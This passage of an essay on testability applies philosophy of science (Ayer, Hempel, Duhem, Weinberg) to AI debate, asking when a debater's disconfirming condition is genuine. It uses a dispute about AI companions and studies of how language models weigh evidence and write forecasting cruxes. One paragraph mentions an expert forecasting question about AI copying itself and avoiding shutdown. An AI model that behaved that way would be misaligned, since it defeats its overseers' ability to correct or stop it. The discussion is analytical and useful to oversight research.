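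This makes the view a good way to sort claims, including those about the distant past, the far future and next year's payrolls, but not a way to tell whether a particular speaker has risked being proved wrong. Someone who said in 1936 that the far side of the moon had mountains could expect to go uncorrected for life, while someone who said it on 6 October 1959, just before the far side was first photographed, might have had to take it back within weeks. Both made the same factual claim, and the same photographs could have counted against it, but only the second speaker ran much risk of being corrected.

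Popper thought that logic alone wouldn't stop scientists from evading refutation. He proposed rules of method that forbid the usual ways of doing so and require scientists to expose a theory to tests in every way they can. Such rules work over years of research, so a debate is too short for them.

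## The view that the observation must follow from the claim

Under a stricter view, an observation counts as a disconfirming condition only if the claim predicts that it won't happen. In the companions debate, "if sales of companion apps fell by half" fails this requirement, because companions could degrade relationships whether sales rose or fell.

The debater can supply the missing connection in a sentence. "People whose relationships have gone bad turn to companions," the debater might say, "so if companions degrade relationships, sales will hold up." Together, the premise and this addition predict steady sales, and a collapse in sales would contradict them. The addition is a bridging premise, an extra assumption that connects a claim to an observation. If debaters can invent bridging premises freely, they can connect any claim to any observation, and the stricter view excludes nothing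 that the permissive one allows. The logical positivists ran into this problem when they tried to define a factual statement.

### How any claim gets an observable consequence

Ayer began by asking whether any observation would be relevant to a statement's truth, but he found "relevant" too vague. Under his more exact first definition, a statement is factual if you can deduce an observation statement from it together with certain other premises, but not from those premises alone. An observation statement records an actual or possible observation, such as "this apple is red".

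He had a good reason to allow other premises. "Most apples are red" does not by itself imply anything about the colour of the apples in a particular bowl. Combined with the premise "the five apples in this bowl are all the apples there are", it implies that at least three of the five are red. The added premise implies nothing about colour on its own, so the claim that most apples are red must have contributed to the conclusion.

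But Ayer put no limit on the other premises. Let *V* be any claim and *O* any observation statement, and let the other premise be "if *V* then *O*". *O* follows from the two together but not from "if *V* then *O*" alone, so *V* counts as factual whatever it is about. Ayer admitted this in his 1946 introduction and credited the objection to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had published *Verification* (1939). In Ayer's example, "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail "this is white".

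Ayer added that the objection applies equally to a definition based on falsification. If *V* is paired with "if *V* then not *O*", observing *O* contradicts the pair. The judge's question "what would prove you wrong?" therefore has the same weakness, which the debater exploits with the sentence about app sales.

Banning bridging premises would be too strict. Ayer thought a ban would stop any hypothetical statement from counting as empirical. It would also exclude the jobs forecast in the minimum-wage argument, because payroll figures can contradict that forecast only if we assume what payrolls would have been without the raise.

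### Ayer's repair and Church's proof

In 1946 Ayer tried to limit the other premises instead, by defining two ways in which observation can bear on a statement:

- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if it entails, together with one or more observation statements, a further observation statement that they don't entail alone.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if it entails, together with certain other premises, a directly verifiable statement that they don't entail alone. Each of the other premises must be true by definition, directly verifiable, or open to an independent demonstration that it is indirectly verifiable.

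A factual statement had to be verifiable in one of these ways. The new rule excludes bridging premises like Berlin's. "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" isn't true by definition, and nobody can derive an observation from it without first establishing that the Absolute is lazy.

Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page book review, found a more elaborate bridge that the rule lets through. The proof needs three observation statements, *p*, *q* and *r*, none of which entails either of the others. For any statement *s* at all, the bridging premise is:

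(not-*p* and *q*) or (*r* and not-*s*)

Suppose that *p* is "the kettle is hot", *q* is "the lamp is on", *r* is "the window is open" and *s* is "AI companions degrade human relationships". The bridging premise then reads: "Either the kettle is not hot and the lamp is on, or the window is open and AI companions do not degrade human relationships." The lecture notes *Verificationism* go through the proof case by case:

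1. Add *p* to the bridging premise. A hot kettle rules out the first half, so the second half must be true and the window is open. A hot kettle alone doesn't entail an open window, so the bridging premise is directly verifiable and Ayer's rule admits it.
2. Now add *s* to the bridging premise instead. If companions degrade relationships, the second half is false, so the first half must be true and the lamp is on.
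3. If the bridging premise doesn't entail *q* alone, then *s* was needed to derive *q*, and *s* is indirectly verifiable.
4. If the bridging premise does entail *q* alone, each half of it must entail *q*, including "*r* and not-*s*". Since *r* alone doesn't entail *q*, not-*s* must contribute something, so not-*s* is directly verifiable.

Either *s* or its denial therefore counts as factual, whatever *s* is. A defender of Ayer can't answer this by saying that perhaps only the denial qualifies, because nobody could sensibly treat "companions don't degrade relationships" as a finding and "companions degrade relationships" as an opinion.

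Once the kettle sentence is added, the debater can invite the judge to look at the lamp. If it is off, the sentence implies that companions don't degrade relationships, and the debater must withdraw the premise. No judge would accept this test, but it satisfies Ayer's rule, because he required only that somebody could test the bridging premises, not that anybody had a reason to believe them.

### A value premise that borrows a test

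Carl Hempel, another philosopher in the positivist tradition, described a simpler trick in a 1950 essay reprinted in *Logical Positivism*. If a statement *S* entails an observation, then "*S* and *N*" entails it too, whatever *N* is. A black swan refutes "All swans are white and the absolute is perfect", so the whole sentence is falsifiable, even though the swan has no bearing on whether the absolute is perfect. Hempel used this to argue against both Ayer's 1946 rule and the requirement that observations be able to refute a factual statement completely.

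This trick needs no strange bridging premise, and people use sentences of this form all the time, such as "Companions cut the time adults spend together, and friendship is the poorer for it." The twelve-month randomised trial could refute this sentence by finding no difference in time. If it does find a difference, the debater can say that the premise survived a randomised trial, even though the trial tested only the half about time. The value premise seems testable only because it is joined to a factual one. "Degrade" is harder to catch because it combines the two in a single word, with no "and" to separate them.

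The judge can ask the debater to state each part separately and name a disconfirming condition for it. Hempel took a similar step when he decided it was useless to keep looking for a rule about which observations a sentence entails. He proposed a restricted language instead, made up of logical words, words for observable characteristics and anything definable from these. A sentence would count as meaningful only if it could be translated into that language. "Companions cut the time adults spend together" is easy to translate. "Friendship is the poorer for it" can be translated only if "poorer" just means that friends spend less time together, and then it adds nothing to the first sentence.

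But a failed translation doesn't prove that a word is evaluative. Hempel thought his first version of the language was too narrow for science, and gave "radioactive" and "introvert" as examples of words that don't name directly observable characteristics. "Lonely" is probably another. The judge can use translation to find the part of a premise that needs attention, but then has to ask the debater what it means.

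### Keeping the claim and dropping the bridge

Suppose *V* and a bridging premise together entail *O*, and *O* turns out to be false. Then *V* and the bridging premise can't both be true, but the speaker may choose which to give up. Ayer noticed this in 1936, and it is one reason Popper thought refutation is never final in practice.

In the companions debate, the debater might offer to withdraw the premise if a survey found that companion users have as many close friends as other people. This offer relies on the bridging premise that people whose relationships get worse lose close friends. Suppose the survey finds equal numbers, and the debater then says that users keep their friends but confide in them less. A second survey finds that they confide just as often, and the debater replies that they no longer mean what they say. The debater has named two definite observations and still holds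 the original premise after both surveys went against him or her.

The debater may have been sincere throughout, since each bridging premise was a reasonable guess about what a degraded friendship would look like. But "degrade" doesn't commit anyone to a particular guess, so the debater can replace each one as it fails.

The narrower claim, that using a companion reduces the time adults spend with other people, also depends on bridging premises. Participants in the trial must keep to their assigned groups, their diaries must be roughly accurate, and twelve months must be long enough for the effect to appear. If the trial found no difference, a debater could blame any of these. But app records would show whether participants kept to their groups, and researchers could compare a sample of diaries with what participants' friends remember. Neither check requires knowing whether companions reduce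 time with other people. If the premises pass, the debater has a much weaker excuse for keeping the claim.

### The link check

The link check is the judge's test of whether the named observation follows from the claim and would not be expected without it. For a disconfirming condition, the prediction that must follow is that the observation won't occur. The judge can carry out the check in four steps:

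1. Write the derivation out, with the claim, every bridging premise and the prediction on separate lines.
2. Strike the claim and see whether the prediction still follows. If the claim has several parts, strike each part in turn.
3. Ask for independent support for each bridging premise, meaning a reason that someone who rejects the claim could accept.
4. Have the debater commit to the bridging premises beforehand, and agree that if the prediction fails, the claim goes and the bridging premises stay.

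Striking the claim exposes predictions that would come true anyway. A debater might offer to withdraw the premise if a large survey found no lonely companion users. Any large group contains some lonely people, so the survey would find some whether or not companions do harm. Striking one part at a time also deals with Hempel's conjunctions. The prediction about time still follows without "friendship is the poorer for it", so the trial doesn't test that part.

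Berlin's kind of bridging premise passes this step, because "if *V* then *O*" doesn't entail *O* without *V*. The judge has to ask why anyone should believe the premise. To make the argument work, the debater in the app-sales case assumed that people with bad relationships buy companions. Studies of who buys companions might support this, but researchers would first need a measure of bad relationships that both debaters accept. If the debaters disagree about what makes a relationship bad, the bridging premise contains the same dispute as the original claim.

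*On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability II* (Lutz, 2011) sets out and criticises the philosopher Elliott Sober's definition of testability. Under that definition, an observation can test one theory against another if the two theories, combined with background assumptions, give it different probabilities. The assumptions must be justified, and their justification mustn't depend on either theory being justified or on how the observation turns out. This requirement would stop a debater from supporting the link between degraded relationships and lost friends by pointing to companion users, whose relationships are the subject of the dispute.

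Lutz argues that even these restrictions are so weak that the definition becomes trivial. He suggests using only "honest sets" of assumptions, in which every assumption is justified and the set includes whatever that justification depends on. For a judge, this means asking what each justification depends on. If the debater supports a bridging premise by citing a survey, for example, the judge should ask why the survey's questions are a fair measure of friendship.

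Some claims give their defenders a reason to distrust the test. Suppose a debater holds that AI companions damage people's ability to recognise good friendship. If users then report that their friendships are excellent, the debater can treat the reports as a symptom of the damage. Roush (2005), in *Testability and Candor*, calls a theory that bears on the reliability of its own test lacking in candor, and argues that such a theory deserves suspicion by default. But she doesn't think the defect makes testing impossible, because researchers may find independent evidence about the assumptions the test relies on. Here they could ask the users' friends, including those who have never used a companion.

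The debater's commitment is useful only when the bridging premises have independent support. Someone who promises to give up the premise if the lamp is off may have to keep that promise, but the lamp being off is not evidence against the premise. When there is good reason to think that degraded relationships leave people with fewer close friends, the commitment stops the debater from switching to confidences as the measure after the first survey. The debater can fairly make some exceptions, such as for a survey that hardly anyone answers, but must name them before seeing the result.

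### Putting numbers on the link

An observation can bear on a claim without following from it. In Ayer's example, blood on his coat might support the hypothesis that he had committed a murder, although a murderer needn't get blood on his coat. Most evidence about relationships is like this, so the judge needs a version of the link check that allows for degrees of support.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update the claim's probability after the observation, the judge converts it into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability.

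Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that companions reduce the time adults spend with other people. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The judge thinks a trial has an 8% chance of finding no difference if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. If the trial finds no difference, the odds fall to 0.15 and the probability to 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.13.

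For comparison, suppose app sales have a 10% chance of halving this year whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is 1, so the odds remain 1.5 and the probability remains 0.6.

The judge can use the same figures to work out how much credit a claim deserves for surviving a test. If the trial finds that users spend less time with other people, the ratio is 92% divided by 20%, or 4.6, and the probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.87. If sales hold steady, the ratio is again 1 and the probability stays at 0.6, so a debater can't support the claim by saying "sales could have collapsed, and they didn't".

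These probabilities still rest on bridging premises. The 8% figure, for instance, assumes that participants keep honest diaries, and a debater who wants a different ratio can dispute that assumption. Using numbers helps because the debater also has to estimate how likely the observation would be if the claim were false.

### Duhem, Quine and the need for bridges

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists need bridging premises too. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997) explains that scientists usually deduce a prediction from a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions and background conditions. When the prediction fails, they can't tell from the deduction alone whether to blame the hypothesis or one of the assumptions. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further, arguing that a person can hold on to any statement, whatever happens,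 by making large enough changes to their other beliefs. If Quine is right, it may seem unfair to object when the debater in the companions case does the same.

The link check allows bridging premises, however, and asks only that they have support of their own. The amount of support makes a large difference to where the blame should fall. Return to the claim that companions degrade relationships, with a probability of 0.6, and to the bridging premise that links it to sales. Assume that the claim rules out a halving of sales if the bridging premise is true, and that otherwise sales have a 10% chance of halving. Assume also that the judge's confidence in the bridging premise doesn't depend on the claim. Sales then halve:

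| Probability of the bridging premise before | Probability of the bridging premise after | Probability of the claim after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

When a predicted observation fails, a bridging premise that was already well supported loses a little credibility, and the claim loses most of its own. The claim loses hardly any if the debater simply made the premise up. Deduction allows a judge to reject either the premise or the claim, but a judge who has asked for independent support for the premise has a reason to prefer one of these options.

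Scientists sometimes rightly drop a bridging premise and keep the theory. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Some kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet that affected Uranus. They assumed instead that an unknown planet was affecting it, worked out where to point a telescope, and found Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried the same with Mercury, proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

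Researchers could check the debater's first retreat, from the number of friends to how much people confide in them, just as astronomers could search for a new planet. They had no way to check the reply that users no longer mean what they confide. A judge who treats every change of bridging premise as cheating would be unfair to honest debaters, who will often be wrong about what their claims predict.

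Dethier, in *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence*, thinks that Duhem's argument rests on a confusion. The assumptions scientists need to derive a prediction may not be the ones they need for the result to count as evidence. In the companions trial, for example, if companions reduce time with other people, heavy users should spend less time with others than they otherwise would. That prediction doesn't depend on assuming random assignment. But without random assignment, finding that companion users spend little time with others is poor evidence for the claim, as it was in the survey of Character.AI users. A judge therefore has to ask what else could have produced the result, as well as check that each line of the derivation follows from the lines above.

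### How well models weigh evidence

An AI judge would need to estimate how strongly a finding bears on a claim. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 96,000 biology cases, which they built from published data on how drugs alter gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits.

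In each case, a model receives a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells, along with up to 16 related experimental results. It then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The model doesn't see the result of the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis. That result determines the correct answer, which is "supported" in half the cases. Biologists with PhDs ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. For the drug cases, they ranked results for the same drug in another cell line highest and unrelated controls lowest.

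Igoe and colleagues revealed the results to a model one at a time and calculated each result's weight from the change in the model's odds. The weight, measured in decibans, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds changed. It is −10 decibans for a factor of 0.1, as in the fall in probability from 0.6 to 0.13, and zero for a factor of 1, as in the sales example.

The models usually updated in the right direction. On average, their confidence rose after supporting results, fell after contrary ones, and changed little after inconclusive ones. They were much worse at judging how much to update. If a model's updates are the right size, a statistic that compares them with actual outcomes equals 1, and lower values mean overreaction. Every model scored below 1. The open model Qwen3 scored 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, so its updates were about eight times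 too large. Some of this overreaction may be random variation between answers, which lowers the statistic for models that state their probabilities in text.

Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 would rank the supported one higher about 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But their stated probabilities were less accurate than always answering 50%. They scored 0.288 and 0.277 on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3 to state accurate probabilities and called them Ibis0. The most accurate version scored 0.177, although it still overreacted to individual results. Another version updated by close to the right amount, scoring 0.89 on the measure of overreaction.

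The mistakes about relevance matter most for the link check. In the drug cases, every model gave too little weight to results from other drugs with the same mechanism. All except Ibis0 gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries, which bear only indirectly on one gene. A judge with a similar weakness might give too much weight to national sales of companion apps, a broad figure that is on topic but has little bearing on anyone's friendships.

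Training in one field may not fix this in another. For example, knowing which drugs share a mechanism wouldn't help a judge decide whether lonely people buy more companion apps. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of the three areas and tested it on the third, its probabilities were still on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses.

The study is only indirect evidence about debate, because nobody chose the results to mislead the models, and no model had to check a written derivation, spot an invented bridging premise or deal with a value judgment. Newer models may do better. Igoe and colleagues used one of these, GPT-6 Astra, as an assistant but didn't test it.

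In a further experiment, Igoe and colleagues asked models to choose which of 16 experiments to look at first, which is close to what an honest debater does when naming a disconfirming condition. They measured how much the chosen result reduced uncertainty about the hypothesis. A random choice reduced it by 0.023 bits, the best choice by a prompted model by 0.062, and a method that used Ibis0 to estimate the value of each experiment before choosing by 0.155. When simply asked to choose, a version of Ibis0 did no better than the other prompted models. So an honest debater may still name a condition that has little bearing on its claim, and may do better if the judge makes it estimate the likelihoods first.

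## The view that the observation must be definite, within reach and likely to be made

If "harm" is defined carefully, the debater's offer to withdraw the premise after a thirty-year randomised trial could pass the link check. The offer still puts the premise at no risk, because the result would come decades after the ruling. On the practical view, a disconfirming condition counts in a debate that ends in a decision only if the observation could be made in time to affect that decision. People must be able to recognise the observation and make it with the methods and money they have, and somebody must be likely to do so. A claim with no such test may still be factual, like Ayer's claim about the far side of the moon, but the speaker risks nothing by making it.

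### Questions that science can't answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg ran into this problem in arguments about nuclear power. His paper *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for factual questions that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer.

In his main example, experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, one two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Regulators cared about the effect of a dose that size because they had accepted a yearly dose of about 170 millirems for part of the public. Researchers would need about 8 billion mice to establish the 0.5% rise by direct experiment at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at the 60% level.

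The numbers are so large because mutations happen by chance, so two groups of mice would differ a little even if nobody irradiated either. Using more mice shrinks this chance difference, but only in proportion to the square root of their number, so it takes four times as many mice to halve it. An effect half as large therefore needs four times the mice, and an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many. With *n* mice in each of two groups, a normal mutation rate *p* and a rise in that rate of *δ*, the requirement is roughly

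*n* = 2*z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

where *z* depends on the confidence level. If the experimenter is looking only for a rise, *z* is about 1.64 at 95% and 0.25 at 60%. The square of their ratio is about 42, which is close to the ratio between Weinberg's two figures for mice. He also considered a dose 30 times higher, to represent what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years. The formula cuts the number of mice by a factor of 30², or 900, to about 9 million, and Weinberg gives about 10 million.

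The same arithmetic limits studies of people. *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population After a Nuclear Accident* reports that researchers would need two perfectly matched groups of 100,000 people to detect a 5% increase in cancer risk, which corresponds to a dose of 100 millisieverts. At a tenth of that dose, each group would need about 10 million people under the inverse-square rule.

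Weinberg's second example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could estimate its probability from the failure rates of individual components, and they got about one in 10 million per reactor per year. But nobody could prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. To measure the rate directly, someone would have to run, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even then, if the estimate were right, they would expect one accident and have about a 37% chance of seeing none.

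Weinberg gave three reasons why a question may lie beyond science. Some answers, like those about the mice and the reactors, would be too expensive to get. Some subjects are too variable, as when President Kennedy had to guess how Khrushchev would behave in the Cuban missile crisis. And some questions, such as which branch of science most deserves support, are about what is valuable rather than what is true.

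Questions of value don't fit Weinberg's own definition, which covers only questions of fact. Putting all three kinds under one name also invites the confusion between fact and value that a judge is trying to avoid. An experiment on eight billion mice would settle the question about mutations, but no experiment, however large, would settle whether electricity is worth the extra mutations.

### The reach check

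The reach check is the judge's test of whether anyone could make the named observation with the time, money and methods available. Weinberg had a similar standard for when a question belongs to science, which was whether researchers could answer it "reasonably rapidly and without disproportionate expense". The judge can ask about five things:

- **Method:** does anyone know how to make the observation?
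- **Sample:** how many people or cases would it take, and are there that many?
- **Time:** how long would it take to get a result?
- **Cost:** how much would it cost, compared with what is at stake in the decision?
- **Permission:** would the law, an ethics committee and whoever holds the data allow it?

There is no method for observing the identical society without AI companions. The thirty-year trial uses a familiar method but would take too long. Permission can be an obstacle even when the observation would otherwise be easy. For example, a companion company might have logs that would settle a question in a day but refuse to release them.

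A debater can also put an observation out of reach by changing one number. Suppose the time adults spend with other people has a standard deviation of 10 hours a week (an invented figure). A trial with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would need about 175 people in each group to detect a loss of three hours a week, and about 17,500 to detect a loss of 18 minutes. A debater who promises to give up the claim only when a trial has ruled out a loss of even 18 minutes a week is asking for a trial about a hundred times larger, though the promise may sound more rigorous.

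Sometimes only part of a premise is within reach. Weinberg considered what would happen in a boiling water reactor if every safety rod failed just as the turbine tripped. Experts agreed that there would be a catastrophe unless the reactor had further protection. But they disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together, and no practical research could settle that question. A judge who separates a premise in this way can give the debater credit for risking the part within reach, but not for the rest.

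Debaters are unlikely to volunteer that a question is out of reach. Weinberg wrote that in the dispute over low-level radiation between the scientists Gofman and Tamplin and most of their colleagues, neither side was quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable. He still favoured adversarial hearings for such questions, partly because he thought they would force scientists to admit where science ends. That depends on somebody asking whether the question can be resolved, and in an AI debate the opponent has a motive to ask, since it gains if the judge sees that the other side's test can't be run.

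### The collection check

An observation can be feasible and still never be made. The collection check tests whether anyone is likely to make it before the decision. The judge asks who would do the work, how they would fund it, when they would finish, and whether they would publish the result.

Suppose the debater has retreated to the narrower claim about time spent with other people, and offers to withdraw it if a twelve-month trial finds no difference. Suppose also that the legislature votes in eighteen months, nobody has offered to sponsor the trial, and the judge sees a 5% chance that somebody will fund, finish and publish it before the vote.

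The judge also needs to estimate how likely the trial, if it happens, is to go against the claim. With the earlier figures for finding no difference (8% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false), a judge who gives the claim a probability of 0.7 gets 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 30%. The chance that a trial goes against the claim before the vote is then 5% × 30%, or 1.5%. If a funded trial were already under way, with an 80% chance of reporting in time, that chance would be 24%, even though the debater would have used the same words.

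The low figure also means that the debater gains little support from pointing out, on the day of the vote, that nobody has refuted the claim. The chance of hearing no adverse result was 99.6% if the claim is true and 96% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, so the judge's probability should rise only from 0.70 to 0.71. If the trial had taken place and found a difference, the probability would have risen to 0.91.

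The judge should ask separately whether the result would be published, because a sponsor may care what the trial finds. A group that campaigns against AI companions has little reason to publicise a trial that found no difference. If the only likely sponsor would publish that result half the time, the risk falls from 1.5% to 0.75%. A companion company might instead hold back a trial that found a large loss of time with friends. The judge can ask whether the sponsor has committed to publishing the result either way.

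A judge who has to rule soon can ask the debater for a prediction about existing data that neither side has analysed. A national survey of how people spend their time might already include questions about chatbots, for example, and an analyst could check the prediction within days. The legislature can also write a review date into the law. A disconfirming condition that can't be tested before the vote could then still affect the policy at the review.

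### A measure, a threshold, a date and a source

Neither check works on a vague condition, because nobody can estimate how hard it would be to make an observation that they couldn't recognise. Forecasters face this problem whenever they write a question that somebody else must later settle. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of whether the United States will have a recession in the next two years and lists smaller questions that might help to answer it. One is whether investment in AI data centres will plateau or contract within six months. The paper rejects another, whether the economy will "show signs of weakness", as too vague to resolve.

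CruxBench tests how well AI models write these smaller questions, which forecasters call cruxes. The score depends on how far prediction market prices move when the answer to the crux is known. Dai and colleagues give a crux zero if nobody can resolve it, since models could otherwise benefit from writing vague ones. A judge can follow the same rule and give no credit for a disconfirming condition that two people could read differently.

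A model may name a vague condition without trying to avoid a test. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which factual questions would divide a set of forecasts about the same event. For a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one prediction was "Does free-throw performance become a decisive factor?" The forecasts actually differed over, for example, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Anyone can look up the turnovers, but to answer the free-throw question people would first have to agree on what makes a factor decisive. The predicted questions matched the real disagreements less well than a random shuffle would have. An honest AI debater might therefore name a condition that is both vague and irrelevant, and the judge may have to help it find a better one.

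To make a condition definite, the debater can fix four things in advance:

- the measure
- the threshold that counts as failure
- the date by which the result must be available
- the source that everyone will accept

"If relationships were flourishing" has none of these. Here is a rewritten version, with an invented questionnaire and an invented trial:

"I would withdraw the premise if the national statistics office reports by 30 June 2028 that adults randomly assigned to use an AI companion for a year averaged no more than two points lower on the 100-point Friendship Scale than adults assigned to go without one."

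This also supplies the comparison that the original lacked. The debater can no longer decide, after seeing a disappointing survey, that it doesn't show flourishing. The two sides should still agree beforehand on what happens if the report is late or half the participants drop out, because otherwise the debater could use either problem to dismiss the result.

Small differences in wording can greatly change a crux's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one question in CruxBench was whether any of them would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When police arrested two suspects on 25 October, the market moved, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already absorbed most of the news, and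 DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. In 84% of the pairs of closely similar cruxes that both gave a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed.

A debater who can guess roughly where a result will fall can set the threshold just beyond it. The judge should ask why the threshold is two points rather than five, and whether the opponent accepts it.

A condition can also be precise but irrelevant, as the sales figure for companion apps was. In the study, 94% of the cruxes written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest model, could be resolved, but its score was not significantly better than that of picking a random moment in the market's history.

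A rewritten condition may still contain the value judgment, because whoever designed the Friendship Scale had to decide what makes a friendship good. The man who stopped phoning his old friend will score lower than before if the scale measures how often people confide in friends, but his score may not change if it measures how satisfied they are with their social lives. Both versions give a definite number, so the judge still needs the link check to choose between them.

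### How much a single observation can settle

A condition can be definite, feasible and likely to be checked, and still leave most of a dispute standing. Forecasters rank cruxes by their value of information, which is how much they expect the answer to reduce uncertainty about the main question. If *p* is the present probability of a "yes" to the main question, uncertainty in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

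The value of information is the current uncertainty, *H*(*p*), minus the average uncertainty that will remain once the answer is known. In the invented calculation, *p* is 0.7 and *H*(*p*) is 0.88 bits. A twelve-month trial that was certain to produce results would remove an expected 0.38 bits. If it had only a 5% chance of producing results before the vote, the expected reduction would be about 0.02 bits.

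The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a study that ranked disputed points in this way. Its 22 participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the start, the median was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% in the sceptical group, which was made up mostly of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. Both groups then spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the questions whose answers would change their minds the most, mainly questions that would resolve by 2030. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

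One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. This is a good model for a debater's answer because it specifies what kind of finding would count, who might make it and by when. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close the gap between the two sides by only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair, or roughly 5%. Some popular topics, including AI's near-term effects on the economy, didn't seem to be strong cruxes.

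The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that no single question did better because, when people disagree a great deal, one question is unlikely to exist that could be expected to close much of the gap. If it did, they would already disagree less. A judge who demanded an observation that would settle the whole argument would therefore reject most honest answers. Asking for one that would change the debater's view by a stated amount is more reasonable.

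Searching for better questions does seem worth the effort. For *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions bearing on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their views. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the AI questions with the most activity on two forecasting platforms. A judge has less time than these interviewers, but can still ask a debater to improve on its first answer.

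### When reach changes

An obvious objection is that reach depends on technology and money, so an observation that is out of reach today may be within reach in ten years. The physicist Harvey Brooks raised a related point in a reply to Weinberg, also titled *Science and Trans-Science* and published in *Minerva*. He found the idea of trans-science useful but argued that Weinberg had mixed questions that the institutions of science are inherently unable to answer with questions that are unanswerable only because of the current state of scientific knowledge.

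Weinberg had himself described a case in which better engineering moved a question by making its hardest version less important. The original US rules allowed people living near a nuclear installation an average dose of up to 170 millirems a year. Engineers then learned to build reactors that released a hundredth of that or less. This brought the dispute much closer to zero emissions, the level at which scientists could agree that there was no danger.

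He later accepted that the boundary might shift. In *The Attack on Science from the Sociology of Knowledge* (1986), a section of an essay published by the National Academy of Engineering, he wrote that science might become able to deal with rarer events as it progressed, though the boundary would remain fuzzy at any stage. Research on radiation has continued to move it. In *Expert panel on monitoring radiation doses from recurrent medical diagnostic procedures* (2025), Martha Linet expects recent and continuing studies to reduce the need to estimate the risks of low doses from data on people who received higher ones.

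Since the reach check doesn't separate facts from values, a judge can attach a date to the result. "Nobody can run this trial before the vote in March" doesn't imply that nobody ever will, and the judge should repeat the check if the legislature postpones the vote. Often the decision can't wait for better methods. Weinberg, in *Science and Its Limits*, called this the regulator's dilemma, because the law requires regulators to act on questions that science can't yet answer. He advised recasting such a question so that the regulation doesn't depend on the unanswerable part, much as the debater did by moving from "degrade" to hours spent with other people.

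Brooks's distinction still helps a judge see what would bring a condition within reach. The thirty-year trial needs a sponsor and time to run. "If relationships were flourishing" needs an agreed measure of flourishing. No amount of money would produce the identical society, so the debater will have to name a different observation. When a condition is out of reach for now, the judge can ask what would change that and who could pay for it. The answers don't settle what the judge should conclude about the premise in the meantime.

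## The view that the speaker's conclusion must change with the evidence

Suppose the twelve-month trial of AI companions is already funded and will report before the legislature votes. The debater offers to withdraw the claim that companions reduce the time adults spend with other people if the trial finds no difference. This condition passes the link, reach and collection checks, so it is live. The trial finds no difference, and the debater withdraws the claim as promised but argues for a bar on companions exactly as before.

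The debater kept the promise, but the trial could not have changed the debater's conclusion. Some philosophers would therefore consider the speaker as well as the claim, and count an observation as a disconfirming condition only if it would change the speaker's conclusion. The same trial could change one person's conclusion but not another's, even if both make the same claim about companions.

### Flew's gardener

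In *Theology & Falsification*, Flew (1950) describes two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must tend the plot, and the other says there is no gardener. They keep watch and see nobody. The believer suggests the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electrified fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but they still find no sign of him. The believer then says the gardener has no scent, makes no sound and can't feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

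A few nights' watching could count against the believer's original claim. After each failed test, the believer added a qualification that made the failure irrelevant, until no test remained. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". He didn't object to every qualification. H. G. Wells's invisible man can't be seen, but people can touch and smell him, so a believer who retreats only that far is still making a claim that evidence could count against. Flew worried that people can keep qualifying a claim, without noticing, until nothing is left of it.

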